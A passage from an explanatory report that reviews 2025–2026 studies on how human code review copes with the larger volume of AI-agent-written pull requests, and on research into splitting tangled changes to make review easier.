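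These results are reassuring about merged code, but less so about the code reviewers receive. The bug and revert figures cover only merged changes, and maintainers had already rejected some of the worst submissions. In Pham and Ghaleb's data, 77 percent of agents' closed pull requests were merged, compared with 83 percent of human ones. Developers also give agents more documentation and other work that is unlikely to introduce serious bugs. A fair comparison would require giving agents and people the same tasks and counting the defects before review.

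The searches also tend to find flaws that are easy to recognise. A pattern search can find a password but not a missing permission check, because a missing check leaves no line to match. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite an analysis by Tambon and colleagues of 333 bugs in code from older language models. The most common kinds were misread requirements and forgotten special cases, and the shipping defect could be either. Developers also considered these kinds the hardest to find and fix.

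More code contains more defects, even if the defect rate per line stays the same. If Meta's developers now produce three times as much code with the same defect rate, reviewers have three times as many defects to find.

### Where faster reading is safe

None of these studies measured how yield changes with reading rate for agent-written code, so they can't be used to set a new limit in lines per hour. They do suggest which parts of a change a reviewer can read faster and which need more time.

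| Part of the change | Suggested pace | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and repetitive tests | Faster | Few decisions per line |
| Moved code and standard boilerplate | Faster, if a tool can confirm that it is unchanged or follows the pattern | Little new behaviour |
| New helper functions | Slower, with a search of the project | They may repeat existing code |
| Conditions, calculations and permission checks | Slower | Misread requirements and special cases are hard to see |
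| Removed tests and changes to automated checks | Slower | They can hide a failure elsewhere |

An agent can produce a clean layout, a fluent description and passing tests for code that is wrong, so none of these belongs in the "faster" rows. The agent's name isn't a good guide either, because the differences between agents in Kraishan's data are confounded with the size of their changes and the tasks developers give them.

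Suppose an agent submits 500 lines, of which 300 are repetitive tests and 200 are new logic. Reading the tests at 1,000 LOC per hour takes 18 minutes, and reading the logic at 200 LOC per hour takes an hour. The average is about 385 LOC per hour, nearly twice the rate the old advice recommends, even though the reviewer followed that advice for the logic. Reading the tests faster makes sense here because the reviewer has reason to expect fewer serious defects in them.

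GitHub's routine is much quicker, allowing ten minutes to check the automated tests, search for duplicates of new functions and follow the most important piece of logic from input to output. For a Claude Code change of 495 lines, the median in Kraishan's data, that is almost 3,000 LOC per hour. A reviewer at that pace is checking only selected parts, so their approval is little evidence that the rest is correct.

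## What happens to human review when agents raise the volume

A team that receives three times as much code can spend more hours on review, read faster, or merge changes that nobody has read. Only the first option maintains the yield. Several studies from 2026 disagree about how teams responded, partly because the volume of code grew far more in some places than in others.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

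*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a very large increase in pull requests at one software company. The unnamed company sells a customer-support platform and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company put no cap on their use of AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, about 90 percent of new pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

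The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. Across the company, the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people who reviewed them grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share that received an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

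The counts do not show a drop in the number of comments reviewers wrote, although these percentages suggest one. The table scales the company's volume to 100 pull requests in early 2025 and assumes that the percentages apply to the same two dates.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With a silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
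| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests with a written comment grew by two-thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did. But of the 210 additional pull requests, only 26 drew a comment, while 96 received a silent approval and 88 had no human review. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the median number of silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Individual reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for the kind of review that produces comments.

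Waiting times also suggest a shortage of review capacity. Before the increase, one in ten merged pull requests with a commented review took longer than about 63 hours from the first commit to the merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the threshold peaked at 66 hours and then fell, but only because a growing share bypassed commented review. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

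### What the older findings predict

The company's figures allow a rough prediction of how much the yield should have dropped. The number of human-reviewed pull requests per reviewer grew by a factor of

3.1 × (68/89) / 1.5 ≈ 1.6

The median pull request also grew about 1.7 times, from 35 to 61 lines. Together, these factors mean each reviewer has about 2.8 times as many lines to read. If reviewers had been reading 200 LOC per hour and spent the same hours as before, they would now have to read about 550 per hour. In the simple search model, with the same constant as before, the yield drops from 70 to about 35 percent.

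This calculation uses medians, but the total amount of reading depends on the average size. He and colleagues also report the lines changed and the pull requests opened per developer, with the size of the largest pull requests capped. Dividing lines by pull requests gives an average of 247 lines per pull request in early 2025 and 288 in April 2026, an increase of 17 percent. With averages, each reviewer's load grew 1.8 times instead of 2.8.

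| | Early 2025 | April 2026, from median sizes | April 2026, from average sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines per reviewer, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Reading rate (LOC per hour) | 200 | 550 | 370 |
| Yield in changes that people review | 70% | 35% | 48% |
| Share of all defects that people find | 62% | 24% | 33% |

The last row is the yield multiplied by the share of pull requests that received a human review. This assumes that pull requests with and without human review have the same number of defects per line. The column based on averages is the better estimate.

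Even that probably overstates the effect of speed. By Paulk's estimate, reading at 370 instead of 200 LOC per hour would lower yield by only 5 to 9 percentage points. If that is right, the share of defects found fell mostly because more pull requests went unreviewed. The drop in coverage alone lowers that share by about 15 points, and faster reading lowers it by another 3 to 6.

The assumption about hours is the weakest, because the study didn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. Some of that extra activity may have been review. People who no longer type most of their code may also have more time in the working day to review. If reviewers had doubled their review time, they could have covered the extra lines without reading faster. The starting rate of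 200 LOC per hour is also just the traditional recommendation, and the company's reviewers may never have read that slowly.

### Why didn't reverts increase?

If human reviewers went from finding 62 percent of defects to finding 33 percent, they would miss 67 of every 100 instead of 38. Unless something else caught the additional missed defects, defects per line of merged code should have risen by about three-quarters.

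He and colleagues found no sign of such a rise in reverts, which declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. In their statistical model, AI use was associated with 1.4 times as many reverts per developer, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

They also checked whether developers had to fix their own AI-written changes more often. In the week after merging a pull request labelled as AI-written, the author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging one without that label. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which a defect shouldn't cause. So developers seemed to be busier after AI-written changes, without spending an unusual share of that activity on fixes.

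The researchers acknowledge that these measures are coarse. For 45.5 percent of merged pull requests, the same author opened a bug fix within the following week, so many of those fixes were probably unrelated to the merged change. The test also misses defects that someone else fixed or that surfaced a month later. Because it compares AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, it can't detect a general decline in review. If reviewers read both kinds less carefully, both would contain more defects and the difference between them could stay at zero.

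The share of changes that get reverted doesn't have that last problem, because it tracks the whole company over time. But it can fall simply because developers add many small changes that nobody would want to undo.

However, in the same study, the estimated number of bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. This could mean that more defects were getting through review, or that agents made it easier to clear a backlog of old bugs. The researchers can't tell which without the company's issue tracker. They also classified pull requests mainly by title, and agents write more regular titles than people do, so some of the increase may be an artefact of that method.

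AI reviewers may have caught defects that people missed. Their coverage more than quadrupled and overtook human coverage soon after the June 2025 target. How much this helped depends on how many real defects such tools find.

The unreviewed changes may also have been the safest ones. A sensible team would sooner skip review of a corrected typo than of a new payment system, and developers may have given agents the easier tasks. If so, the 99 pull requests without human review in the table would contain far fewer defects than the 65 with comments.

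Human review may never have prevented many reverts. Most of the sampled reviews at Cisco found no defects, and most comments at Microsoft were not about defects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team used to revert 20 of every 1,000 pull requests and that reviewers stopped another 5 that would have been reverted. If reviewers now stop only half as many, reverts rise from 20 to 22.5 per 1,000. That increase would be very hard to see in one company's monthly data.

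All of these explanations could be partly right, and the last seems the most underrated. It means that the flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, as He and colleagues interpret it, but can't be used to distinguish a yield of 35 percent from one of 70 percent.

### Fewer comments per line on GitHub

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared pull requests merged in the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with those merged in the nine months to June 2026. The sample covered 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. The paper argues that auditors should question AI developers about the work they approve, so evidence of declining attention supports its case.

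The table leaves out accounts that merged 300 or more pull requests in any quarter studied. The second and third rows are calculated from the totals that Bodkin and colleagues give.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with a human review | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
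| Human comments per kLOC | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46 percent of the early 2024 level in pull requests where Bodkin and colleagues detected no AI use, and to 36 percent where they did. This was mainly because pull requests grew. Reviewers left 24 percent fewer comments per pull request, while the number of lines rose by 65 percent in pull requests with no detected AI use and more than doubled in the others.

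This is still a sign of less thorough review, since three times as many similar lines should give a careful reader about three times as much to comment on. But the line counts include generated files, which nobody needs to discuss. Automated tools may also now make the style complaints that people used to write. In both cases the measure has the same weakness as SmartBear's found density.

The column for pull requests without detected AI is also an imperfect comparison, because some of them contain AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues identified AI use from traces such as account names, branch names and signatures, which many tools never leave. The undetected AI use may be why the two kinds of pull request look so similar.

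The difference in review coverage depends on how the repositories are weighted. When they are weighted by number of regular contributors instead of pull requests, AI-written and human-written changes both have a review rate of about 78 percent. The lower rate for AI-written changes therefore comes mainly from projects with many pull requests and few regular contributors. Agarwal and colleagues calculated rates for each project before combining them and also found lower coverage for agents' pull requests on GitHub, though the gap was narrowing. In every month they studied, agents' pull requests had a shorter median time to merge than human ones.

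By the second quarter of 2026, 42 high-volume accounts produced 15 percent of the merged pull requests, up from 5 percent in early 2024. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and only 20 percent in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout, the June rate was 44 percent, so much of the decline comes from newer or less active projects. Bodkin and colleagues selected these accounts by volume alone and didn't check how much of their code came from AI.

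### What people write on agents' pull requests

Comment counts don't show what reviewers were looking for, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies that examined the content of reviews. Haider and Zimmermann sorted 19,450 comments on 3,177 agent-written pull requests into 12 themes. Besides correctness, reviewers often raised documentation, code structure, style, tests and security. Duma and colleagues found that many AI-written pull requests had no review, and that people who did take part were often steering the agent, which is different from judging its work independently.

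A comment such as "now add a test for the empty basket" may come from the person who gave the agent its task. Counting such a comment as review overstates how thoroughly the code was checked.

Reviewers may also need more exchanges before agent-written code is acceptable. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human code, across 278,790 conversations. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the merge, after adjusting for size, author and month. They received about 9 percent more human comments, but no more rounds of review.

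That seems to conflict with the picture of reviewers who approve without comment, but both can be true if reviewers concentrate on fewer pull requests and discuss those at greater length. After June 2025, the company's average number of human comments per pull request rose while the share of pull requests with any reviewer comment fell. Some of these human comments may also be authors' replies to AI reviewers.

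Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries suggests how reviewers decide where to focus. Few respondents treated AI authorship as a reason to reject a change. They looked for a limited scope, a reason that fits the project, evidence beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. When these were missing, they were more likely to postpone the review or pass it to someone else. The researchers call the missing information "reviewability debt" because the reviewer has to supply what the change's author left out.

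### Longer reviews at 655 firms

The largest study found that firms responded mainly by spending more time on review. Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, analysed records of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, which let them compare changes at the adopters with changes at firms that had not yet adopted. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives these estimates from their working paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*:

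| | Change after adopting coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Duration of active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

If firms reviewed the same share of their code as before, reviewers covered 44 percent more lines in 43 percent more time, so their reading rate barely changed. In that case, the older research predicts no change in yield. Each pull request was only about 6 percent longer (1.44/1.357 ≈ 1.06), so comments per line rose by about 30 percent, whereas they fell on GitHub.

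The company in He and colleagues' study also expanded its review capacity by a similar amount. It had 1.5 times as many reviewers, which meant 50 percent more review time if each spent the same hours as before. But its pull requests more than tripled, whereas those at the 655 firms grew by about a third. Organisations may be able to find 40 or 50 percent more time for review when developers write less code by hand, and review may become thinner only when volume grows much faster than that. Meta's developers, whose code output roughly tripled in a year, would be well past that point. This would reconcile the two results, but it remains a hypothesis because only one company has been studied in such detail.

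Chen and Stratton's labour figures are estimates. A review can stay open for an extra day without anyone spending more time reading the code, so its duration doesn't measure reading time. Comments can also come from AI review tools, which 79 percent of the firms had adopted, although people still wrote most of the comments.

Woodruff, a software developer, had written two days earlier that most teams react to a flood of code by approving it without reading it properly. After seeing the study, Woodruff withdrew that claim and now describes review as a safeguard that works under a heavy load. Woodruff also notes that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than average, and that the paper has no data on outages. In one of the economists' 21 interviews, however, an engineer described outages from AI-generated code, after which the employer required senior approval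 for such code.

Assigning more people adds reviewing hours immediately but may not expand capacity much, because new reviewers learn the system slowly. At the 655 firms, 82.8 percent of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. In the Microsoft study by Bosu and colleagues, reviewers who knew the code left more useful comments.

Other data suggest that much of the additional code never reaches users. Chen and Stratton found that firms resolved only about 14 percent more work items, a borderline result. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers, three generations of AI tools together raised commits by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. The researchers attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. Review is an obvious candidate, though Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied Chen and Stratton's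 data, also lists gathering requirements, design decisions, testing and coordination between teams.

Not every data set shows stable quality. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from another analytics vendor, Faros AI, for more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests, and these were 154 percent larger on average. Review time rose by 91 percent and the number of bugs by 9 percent. If all these figures describe the same teams, the number of bugs per pull request fell. Reviewers would also have faced about five times as many lines (1.98 × 2.54 ≈ 5.0), so the rise in bugs is surprisingly small. That again suggests that many of the extra lines were simple or that bug counts are a poor measure of yield.

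### What reviewers at Microsoft report

Review records don't show why a reviewer approved a change without comment. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked reviewers at Microsoft directly. They interviewed 24 developers, most chosen for their heavy review load, and then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on a pull request. The survey ran in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses, some partial.

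| Experience while reviewing | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
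| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

Reviewers often noticed that they were reading less thoroughly than they should, which is the most direct evidence that at least some silent approvals reflect haste. One interviewee said of authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." More than half of the respondents also found review more mentally draining than before and had less patience for it, so they may be less attentive even if they spend the same number of hours on it.

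The last row fits the finding that agents write adequate descriptions. Reviewers now lack context less often, but more of them encounter authors who can't justify what the code does. Reviewers can therefore no longer infer much from a good description about how well the author understands the change. One interviewee used to read trusted colleagues' code less rigorously, but now felt obliged to scrutinize every pull request as if an intern had written it.

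Some of the change was deliberate. Among respondents, 71 percent said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. Some interviewees said AI tools now removed many small faults before human review. Others focused on higher-level concerns because they had too much code to review any other way. Within a pull request, 57 percent of respondents had become more selective about what they looked at, and only 34 percent had set aside more time for review.

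Of the respondents, 82 percent had used AI for review, and most users thought it made their reviews faster and better. Yet users found it slightly harder to keep up with the review volume than non-users did. Newman and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI, but the result does not support the idea that these tools have solved the capacity problem.

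These findings are self-reported, and only 9 percent of the people invited took part. Those annoyed by AI-written code may have been more willing to answer. Interviewees complained that authors ignored their comments and repeated mistakes, while survey respondents said on balance that both happened less often than before AI. People with the heaviest review loads probably see the worst of these problems, and they also approve a large share of the code.

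### Which remedies reviewers found helpful

Survey respondents also reported which strategies they had used or seen, and which two of those had helped most. The last column divides the third column by the second to estimate what share of the people who had used or seen a strategy put it in their top two.

| Strategy | Used or seen | In the top two, all respondents | In the top two, those who knew it |
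|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change first | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Authors explain the intent behind a change | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge of the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Management encourages review | 27% | 16% | 59% |
| Changes must be ready before review starts | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| A rule blocks changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% | 61% |
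| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% | 35% |

Newman and colleagues rank self-review first and a rule that blocks oversized changes seventh out of 14. But few people had worked with such a rule. Among those who had, about 61 percent put it in their top two, nearly the same share as for self-review. The rule's low rank therefore reflects how rare size limits are at least as much as how well they work.

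The last column has its own bias, since someone who has seen only two strategies will pick both. The percentages also don't measure defects. A size limit can make reviewing more pleasant without helping reviewers find more defects, and self-review may feel helpful because it moves work to someone else. Still, adding people or hours did surprisingly poorly, given that the older research treats time as the main way to raise yield. Perhaps reviewers would prefer a smaller amount of bad code to extra time for reading it.

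### A change too large to read

When agents produce code at extreme volume, human reviewers can't keep up by working more hours. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

At the recommended pace of 200 LOC per hour, one person would need about 2,700 hours, or 67 working weeks, to read that much code. To finish in 11 eight-hour days, that person would have to read about 6,100 LOC per hour, at which the search model gives a yield of 4 percent. Finishing in the same time at the recommended pace would take 30 full-time readers. These figures use the size of the original code, and the Rust version may be longer or shorter.

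A translation is easier to check than a new feature because the old program defines what the new one should do. Developers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results, or apply the old program's tests to the new one. This can check far more behaviour than a person could by reading, although it misses faults that appear only with inputs nobody tried. The free-shipping rule in the online shop has no older program to compare with, so someone would still have to check the condition against the description.

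## Ways to divide a change, and experiments on divided changes

When people have to read a large change, the common advice is to divide it first, either by size, so that each unit has fewer lines, or by purpose, so that each unit covers one concern, however long it is.

### One tangled change, divided both ways

Suppose an agent submits a tangled change to the online shop. It makes large orders ship free, and it also stores a phone number with each order. Each of the four files has 100 changed lines, and these are the ones that matter:

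```
 basket_page.py
+    if total >= 50:
+        show("Your order ships free")

 order.py
+    phone = ""

 order_page.py
+    show(order.phone)

 shipping.py
+    if total > 50:
+        return 0
```

The simplest division by size cuts the alphabetical list in the middle. A division by purpose sorts the files by what they are for.

| | One unit of 200 lines | The other unit of 200 lines |
|---|---|---|
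| By size | `basket_page.py`, `order.py` | `order_page.py`, `shipping.py` |
| By purpose | `basket_page.py`, `shipping.py` | `order.py`, `order_page.py` |

Four files form six pairs, and either division leaves only one pair in each unit. Dividing by purpose keeps related files together, whereas dividing by size groups unrelated files and puts the conflicting `>=` and `>` in different units.

In the simple search model, dividing a change into shorter units doesn't by itself raise the yield. Dividing it by purpose could still help at the same reading speed, because the reviewer would know what each line is supposed to do and would read less unrelated code between related parts.

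A 2,000-line change with a single purpose can't be divided by purpose. Its author can only break it into steps, such as storing some data first and using it later, and submit them as stacked pull requests. A reviewer of an early step then has to judge code without yet seeing how it will be used.

### Grouping edits by definitions and uses

Authors often leave changes tangled, so researchers have built tools to divide them. One of the best known is ClusterChanges, which Barnett, Bird and colleagues developed at Microsoft and described in *Helping Developers Help Themselves* (2015). It starts with the separate blocks of added or altered lines in a change, and splits any block that runs across two methods (functions that belong to a class). It then links two blocks if one of these conditions holds:

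1. Both are in the same method.
2. One defines something, such as a variable or a method, that the other uses.
3. Both use something that the changed files define but that the change itself leaves alone.

Blocks connected by any chain of links form a group. If A links to B and B links to C, all three are in the same group, even if A and C have nothing in common.

Freire (2016), whose thesis repeats part of the Microsoft study, gives a small example. A developer adds an age to a class that represents a person, and also fixes two methods that handled the first name instead of the last name. The change has five blocks. The second rule links the new age field to the two new methods that read and set it. The third rule links the two repaired methods because both use the existing last-name field. No rule links the two sets, so the result is one group for the new feature and one for the bug fix.

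On the shop's change, ClusterChanges would join `order.py` and `order_page.py` because one defines `phone` and the other uses it. But it would put the two shipping conditions, the lines a reviewer most needs to compare, in separate groups because they never refer to each other and each uses its own variable called `total`. It also ignores deleted lines, so an edit that only removed a permission check would not appear in any group.

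Tao and Kim (2015), in *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, used broader rules. Their method puts all formatting-only changes into one group. It links lines, including deleted ones, when one can affect a value that the other uses. It also links edits that look alike, such as five return statements that all gain the same `.clone()`, if the altered text scores at least 0.8 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The shop's two conditions score about 0.97, so this rule would probably put them together.

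To check the results, three people divided 78 tangled changes from four open-source projects by hand and agreed on a solution for each. The automatic method produced exactly the same division for 54 of them, or 69 percent. Sometimes it divided too much, as when it separated two edits that each removed an unnecessary type conversion because one deleted `(long)` and the other `(int)`. Sometimes it divided too little, as when it failed to separate a trivial clean-up from the rest of a change.

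### How many changes are tangled?

Tao and Kim read 453 changes and found that 78 of them, or 17 percent, were tangled. The share ranged from 8 to 29 percent across projects. ClusterChanges gave a much higher figure at Microsoft, finding more than one group in nearly 42 percent of 1,000 changes to Office, not counting groups confined to a single method or block. Freire applied the same technique to 1,000 pull requests from ten popular Java projects on GitHub and got 22 percent.

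The changes at Microsoft were larger, which probably explains much of the gap. But a tool also counts one purpose as two when it misses a link. When the researchers looked at changes with many small groups, they found that the tool had missed links such as a renaming across many methods. So the 42 percent is best read as the share of changes that the tool would divide.

None of these older samples includes code written by agents, so they don't show whether agents' changes are more tangled. Those changes may well be, since an agent can produce a whole feature, its tests and a few unrequested clean-ups at once.

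### What the early user studies measured

The Microsoft researchers interviewed 20 developers within three days of submitting a change that the tool had divided into two to five main groups. According to Freire's summary, 16 said the main groups were correct and complete. Two said that the whole change belonged together, and the other two wanted some of the leftover blocks to form another group. Eighteen wanted to use the tool on their next changes. The developers had written the changes and already understood them, so the interviews show that the groups made sense but not that they helped a reviewer find anything.

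Tao and Kim tested 18 computer science students. Each student answered questions about six changes listed file by file and six others divided into groups. Half of the students started with each arrangement, and the changes that one half saw listed file by file were divided into groups for the other half.

| | Listed by file | Divided into groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for correct answers | 7.94 | 9.40 |
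| Average time | 35.9 minutes | 40.6 minutes |

The students scored 18 percent higher when the changes were divided, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). They also took 13 percent longer, perhaps because the display was new to them. They therefore earned only about 5 percent more points per minute, and some of the gain in scores may have come from spending longer on the code.

The questions matter even more because most asked what a change did, and several told students to describe the issues it addressed. Showing students a change already sorted into three groups gives them part of that answer. Only one of the twelve sets of questions asked directly whether anything in the change was wrong.

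That question concerned a real fault in Ant, a tool for building Java programs. A developer had renamed a method's parameter without updating the line that used it. The tests passed, and the developer noticed the mistake only afterwards. The automatic method had put these few lines in a group of their own, where Tao and Kim spotted the fault while checking the results. This example shows how division might help, but it is only one case, and Tao and Kim don't report how many students found the fault.

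The changes were also small, averaging 38 lines, and Tao and Kim chose them from the 54 that their method had divided correctly. A reviewer using the tool at work would also get wrong divisions for about three in ten tangled changes, and nobody knows how much harm those do.

### One pull request against two

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) counted the defects that participants found in review. The 28 participants were 12 professional developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students. They first added three small features to JPacman, an arcade game of about 3,000 lines of Java, to get to know the code, and then reviewed a change to it.

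The change gave one of the game's enemies new behaviour. It also moved a method from the separate enemy classes into the class they share, a move that should not have altered how the game works. The change had about 100 lines in seven files, with three seeded defects. Fourteen people received it as one pull request, and the other fourteen received it as two, one for the new behaviour and one for the moved method. The researchers assigned people at random, after balancing the groups for experience and knowledge of the game. Participants worked on GitHub, wherever they liked and without a time limit, while software recorded their screens.

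The yields below are calculated from the number of defects each group could have found, which is 14 × 3 = 42.

| | One tangled pull request | Two pull requests | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 20 of 42 | 17 of 42 | 0.6 |
| Yield | 48% | 40% | |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds | 0.66 |

Dividing the change did not help people find defects. The group with two pull requests found three fewer in total, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only one participant found the third defect, so in practice the comparison depends on the other two.

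The groups also understood the purpose of the change equally well, judging by a questionnaire. But those with two pull requests rated the change as better structured, and some people in the other group asked for the two parts to be separated. Reviewers evidently prefer divided changes, even when dividing them makes no visible difference to what they find.

The one significant result on review performance is the drop in false alarms, which are comments that report a defect where there is none. One reviewer, for example, wanted to remove a method from the shared class, thinking that only one enemy used it, when the others did too. Fewer comments like that would save authors time. But the reported averages and spreads imply that only six people in one group and one in the other raised a false alarm, one each, and an exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.08. The researchers also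 tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a chance finding more likely.

In the screen recordings, people with two pull requests more often opened related files to see how the changed code fitted in. Di Biase and colleagues suggest that this may have stopped them from reporting problems that weren't there. Their breakdown of the false alarms only partly supports this, because three of the six in the tangled group came from reviewers who had looked at the context first, and so did the only one in the group with two pull requests.

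The spread in the data indicates that a few talkative reviewers account for much of the apparently large difference in suggested improvements. Later papers have been less careful. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the field, lists an increase in suggested improvements among the benefits of dividing changes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) states that tangled pull requests "significantly impede defect detection", an effect this experiment tested for but did not find.

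### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

A result that isn't significant can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to see it. A standard approximation gives the smallest true difference that an experiment would detect 80 percent of the time, at the usual 5 percent threshold:

detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × s × √(2/n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the number of defects each person finds, and n is the number of people in each group. With s at about 0.77 and n at 14, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect was 0.8 defects per person. There were three defects to find, so this is 27 percentage points in yield, and dividing the change would have had to raise the yield from 48 to about 75 percent. Detecting a difference of 10 points would have taken about 100 people in each group.

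The observed difference was 7 points in favour of the tangled change, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 27 points worse with division to 13 points better. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least for a change like this one, but a moderate benefit or a moderate harm is still possible. Di Biase and colleagues recommend dividing changes partly on the grounds that it did reviewers no harm, but their data are insufficient to establish this.

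The change was also small. At 100 lines, it was well within even the strictest popular limits, and dividing it produced two smaller changes that were each easy to read in one sitting. Large changes may be hard to review because people tire, skim the last files or forget what they read an hour ago, but this change was too small to cause those problems, so the experiment could not show whether division reduces them. Di Biase and colleagues say that larger changes might give different results.

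The times in the table correspond to similar reading speeds, about 420 LOC per hour for the tangled change and 450 for the divided one. Both are more than twice the traditional limit. The experiment therefore tested whether sorting a short change by purpose helps fairly fast readers see defects, and it found no sign that it does.

This provides little evidence about the effect of dividing a 2,000-line change into ten parts. The whole change would take almost five hours to read at 420 LOC per hour, and reviewers might well read the tenth part more carefully if it arrived separately the next morning. But they might also skim the ten small pull requests and approve them all in ten minutes.

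This result conflicts with Tao and Kim's less than it appears to. Each of their students worked with both divided and undivided changes, so differences in ability mattered less and a modest effect was easier to detect. The students also mostly answered questions about what the code did. Both results would make sense if dividing a change helps people describe it but does little to help them find defects when the change is short.

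### Newer methods that use language models

Language models can compare the purposes of edits, so they should be able to group the shop's two shipping conditions, which share a purpose but no definition. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025) describes ColaUntangle, in which several model-based agents discuss how to group the edits. Some agents analyze links in the code, and others analyze links in meaning. ColaUntangle was 44 percent more effective than the best earlier method on C# changes and 82 percent more effective on Java changes.

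Tests of tools that divide changes often combine several real commits into one and measure how well a tool recovers the originals. A high score shows that the tool's divisions closely match the developers' commits, but not that dividing the change improves review.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* that a sensible grouping of changes can still leave the program broken between commits. For example, if one commit makes an online shop's basket page import a new function and only the next commit adds that function, the shop won't start after the first commit, so nobody can test that commit alone.

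RucTangle asks an agent to sort a change into an ordered list of commits, each with a message that explains its purpose. A program applies the commits one at a time and checks after each that the project's tests can at least load. If they can't, the program tries a different order, then asks the agent to revise the plan, up to twice. As a last resort, it merges the faulty commit with the next one. The final code is always identical to that of the original change.

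Jiang and colleagues tried this on 131 agent-written changes to Python projects, with a median of 350 added lines in seven files. RucTangle divided them into a median of eight commits, and every version along the way passed the check. With four other methods, 21 to 37 percent of the divided changes had at least one version that failed. The process took less than five minutes per change, so time is no longer much of an obstacle to dividing agent-written code.

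The same test gives a rare comparison between dividing a change finely and dividing it by purpose, and the finer division did not separate the work any better. One of the simpler methods turned every separate block of changed lines into its own commit, which produced 30 commits per change on average, compared with RucTangle's 9. If a method separates the functions of a change well, the tests that the change was meant to fix should start to pass at many different points. With the simpler method, 61 percent of these tests started to pass at a single commit, compared with 55 percent for RucTangle.

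Jiang and colleagues then measured whether divided changes help AI agents repair code. They took 453 agent-written changes that had broken some tests and asked two models to fix them, with and without RucTangle's commits. With the commits, the success rate rose from 26.9 to 31.3 percent for one model and from 30.8 to 36.0 percent for the other. They also tested four more models on a smaller sample. Two did better with the commits, one did the same and one did slightly worse.

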